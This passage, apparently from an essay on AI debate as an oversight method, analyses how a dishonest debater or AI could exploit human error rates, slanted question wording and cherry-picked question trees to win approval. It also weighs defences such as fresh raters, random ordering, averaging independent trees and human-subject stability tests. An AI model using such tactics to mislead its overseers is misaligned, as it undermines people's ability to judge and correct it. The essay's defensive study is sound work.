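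A bigger problem is whether μ should be the distribution of questions that people ordinarily answer or of those that trained debaters bring them. Suppose ε is 1%, and questions about acceptable harm make up 1 in 1,000 ordinary questions but half of those in the triage debate. If μ is the ordinary distribution, Bob can overwrite every question about acceptable harm, so no program could win approval. If μ is the debate's own distribution, he can overwrite only 1 in 50 of them. If a slanted wording misleads people on 10 in 50, Alice can rely on the wrong answers that Bob couldn't overwrite. The ordinary distribution is therefore safe but may make the defence useless. Using the debate's distribution avoids this, but is safe only if people rarely err on the strange questions that debaters favour.

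Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, raised two objections in the comments. The first was that experiments can't reveal ε when there are no true answers to compare with the human ones. The second was an analogy in which the debate is about one particular computer program, and the human is replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop running. Only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask the oracle are relevant to that program, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them within his budget. Alice then seems to have little chance unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

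Irving's reply to the first objection was that teams of experts with more time can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing those with ordinary answers gives some idea of ε if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on the task, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing".

The first half of the reply works for the number of missed strokes, because a careful team can find the true figure. A team of experts would also give a more considered answer about the acceptable number of misses, but ordinary answers that differ from it count as errors only if the experts' view is already the standard. Under the second half, developers no longer measure safety directly. If they choose ε to keep debates productive, it may be smaller than people's real error rate, and they wouldn't know. Dai's analogy seems right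 when μ is broad, and it raises the same difficulty as acceptable harm. A narrower μ gives Alice a chance, but then the assumption about human error has to hold for exactly the questions μ covers.

### Fresh raters, random order and rival trees

Some defences only require the overseer to organise the work differently. One is to give each question to someone who has answered none of the others, so that earlier questions can't anchor the answer or change its standard of comparison. This is the closest that people can come to the formal oracle, which has no memory.

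Using fresh raters for each question takes much more time, because each new person has to learn the background. Suppose a tree has 30 questions, each needs 25 answers, the background takes 20 minutes to read and each answer takes 2 minutes. If the same 25 people answer everything, the work takes about 33 hours in total. With fresh raters, it takes 750 people and 275 hours. Fresh raters also see less of the case, which hurt Ought's judges, and they can't notice when two sensible choices add up to a bad one. For linked decisions about the hospital and the clinic, the overseer should show one person the combined outcomes instead.

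Randomising the order takes almost no effort and stops anyone from choosing the order that suits them, though it doesn't remove order effects. Gallup, for example, could average the results from its two orders and report about 53.5% for Clinton. That figure is no more accurate than 50% or 57%, but it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of order. When preferences among three programs form a cycle, a random order of comparison gives each program a one in three chance of winning. This is fair to the developers, but patients might reasonably expect a hospital to have a better way of choosing.

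The most direct defence against a slanted tree is to have several people or teams build trees without seeing one another's, then average the results. This greatly reduces how much an AI can gain by selecting a favourable tree. In the earlier calculation, an AI gained 8.9 points by picking the best of 100 versions with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If that tree is one of five, and people without a stake build the other four, the average rises by less than 2 points.

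Averaging is worse at removing errors that the trees share. If single trees have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5, the average of five has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and even averaging a hundred would not bring this below 3.5. The builders therefore need to differ in training and background, or they will all leave out the same branch, as the mechanics did with the shortened fault tree. Five trees also need about five times as many answers as one, and the people who can give them may be scarce.

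Disagreement among the trees is useful information. If four trees approve the program and one rejects it because only that tree includes a question about strokes in young patients, the overseer should read that tree and not just count it as one vote in five. If the trees disagree about whether 2 misses are acceptable, there may be nothing more to find out.

### Testing whole protocols on people

The defences interact, so testing them one at a time can't show how a full protocol would behave. UK AISI's agenda proposes the most relevant experiment, on which it knew of no earlier work. Researchers would make small changes to the inputs of an oversight protocol, run the protocol with human participants and measure how much the output changes. UK AISI proposes this because theorists may never be able to prove their protocols stable. The agenda also asks for a test of prover-estimator debate with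 people in the roles.

For the triage tree, such an experiment could run the whole procedure many times, half with the original questions and half with a rewording that moves each answer by about 5 points. The change in the verdict would give an estimate of K, the factor by which the procedure enlarges a shift. If K is 3, approval would move by 15 points, and about 160 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the change. With five leaf questions per run, that requires roughly 1,600 human answers. If K is 1, the experiment would need over 15,000. Researchers could therefore identify a dangerously unstable procedure with far fewer answers than they would need to show that a procedure is stable.

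Such an experiment would still test only the rewordings the researchers thought of. A harder version would reward an AI for finding rewordings that change the verdict but that a neutral panel accepts as fair. How much the AI changed the verdict after a stated number of attempts would indicate the risk better than an average over harmless paraphrases.

The agenda also proposes pooling the answers of several raters, weighting them by confidence and letting the raters talk first. Carro and colleagues later tested all three and found that confidence-weighted votes were the most accurate and that discussion after the debate didn't help. Their judges saw only one fixed pair of statements per debate, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these methods would work if the questions changed.
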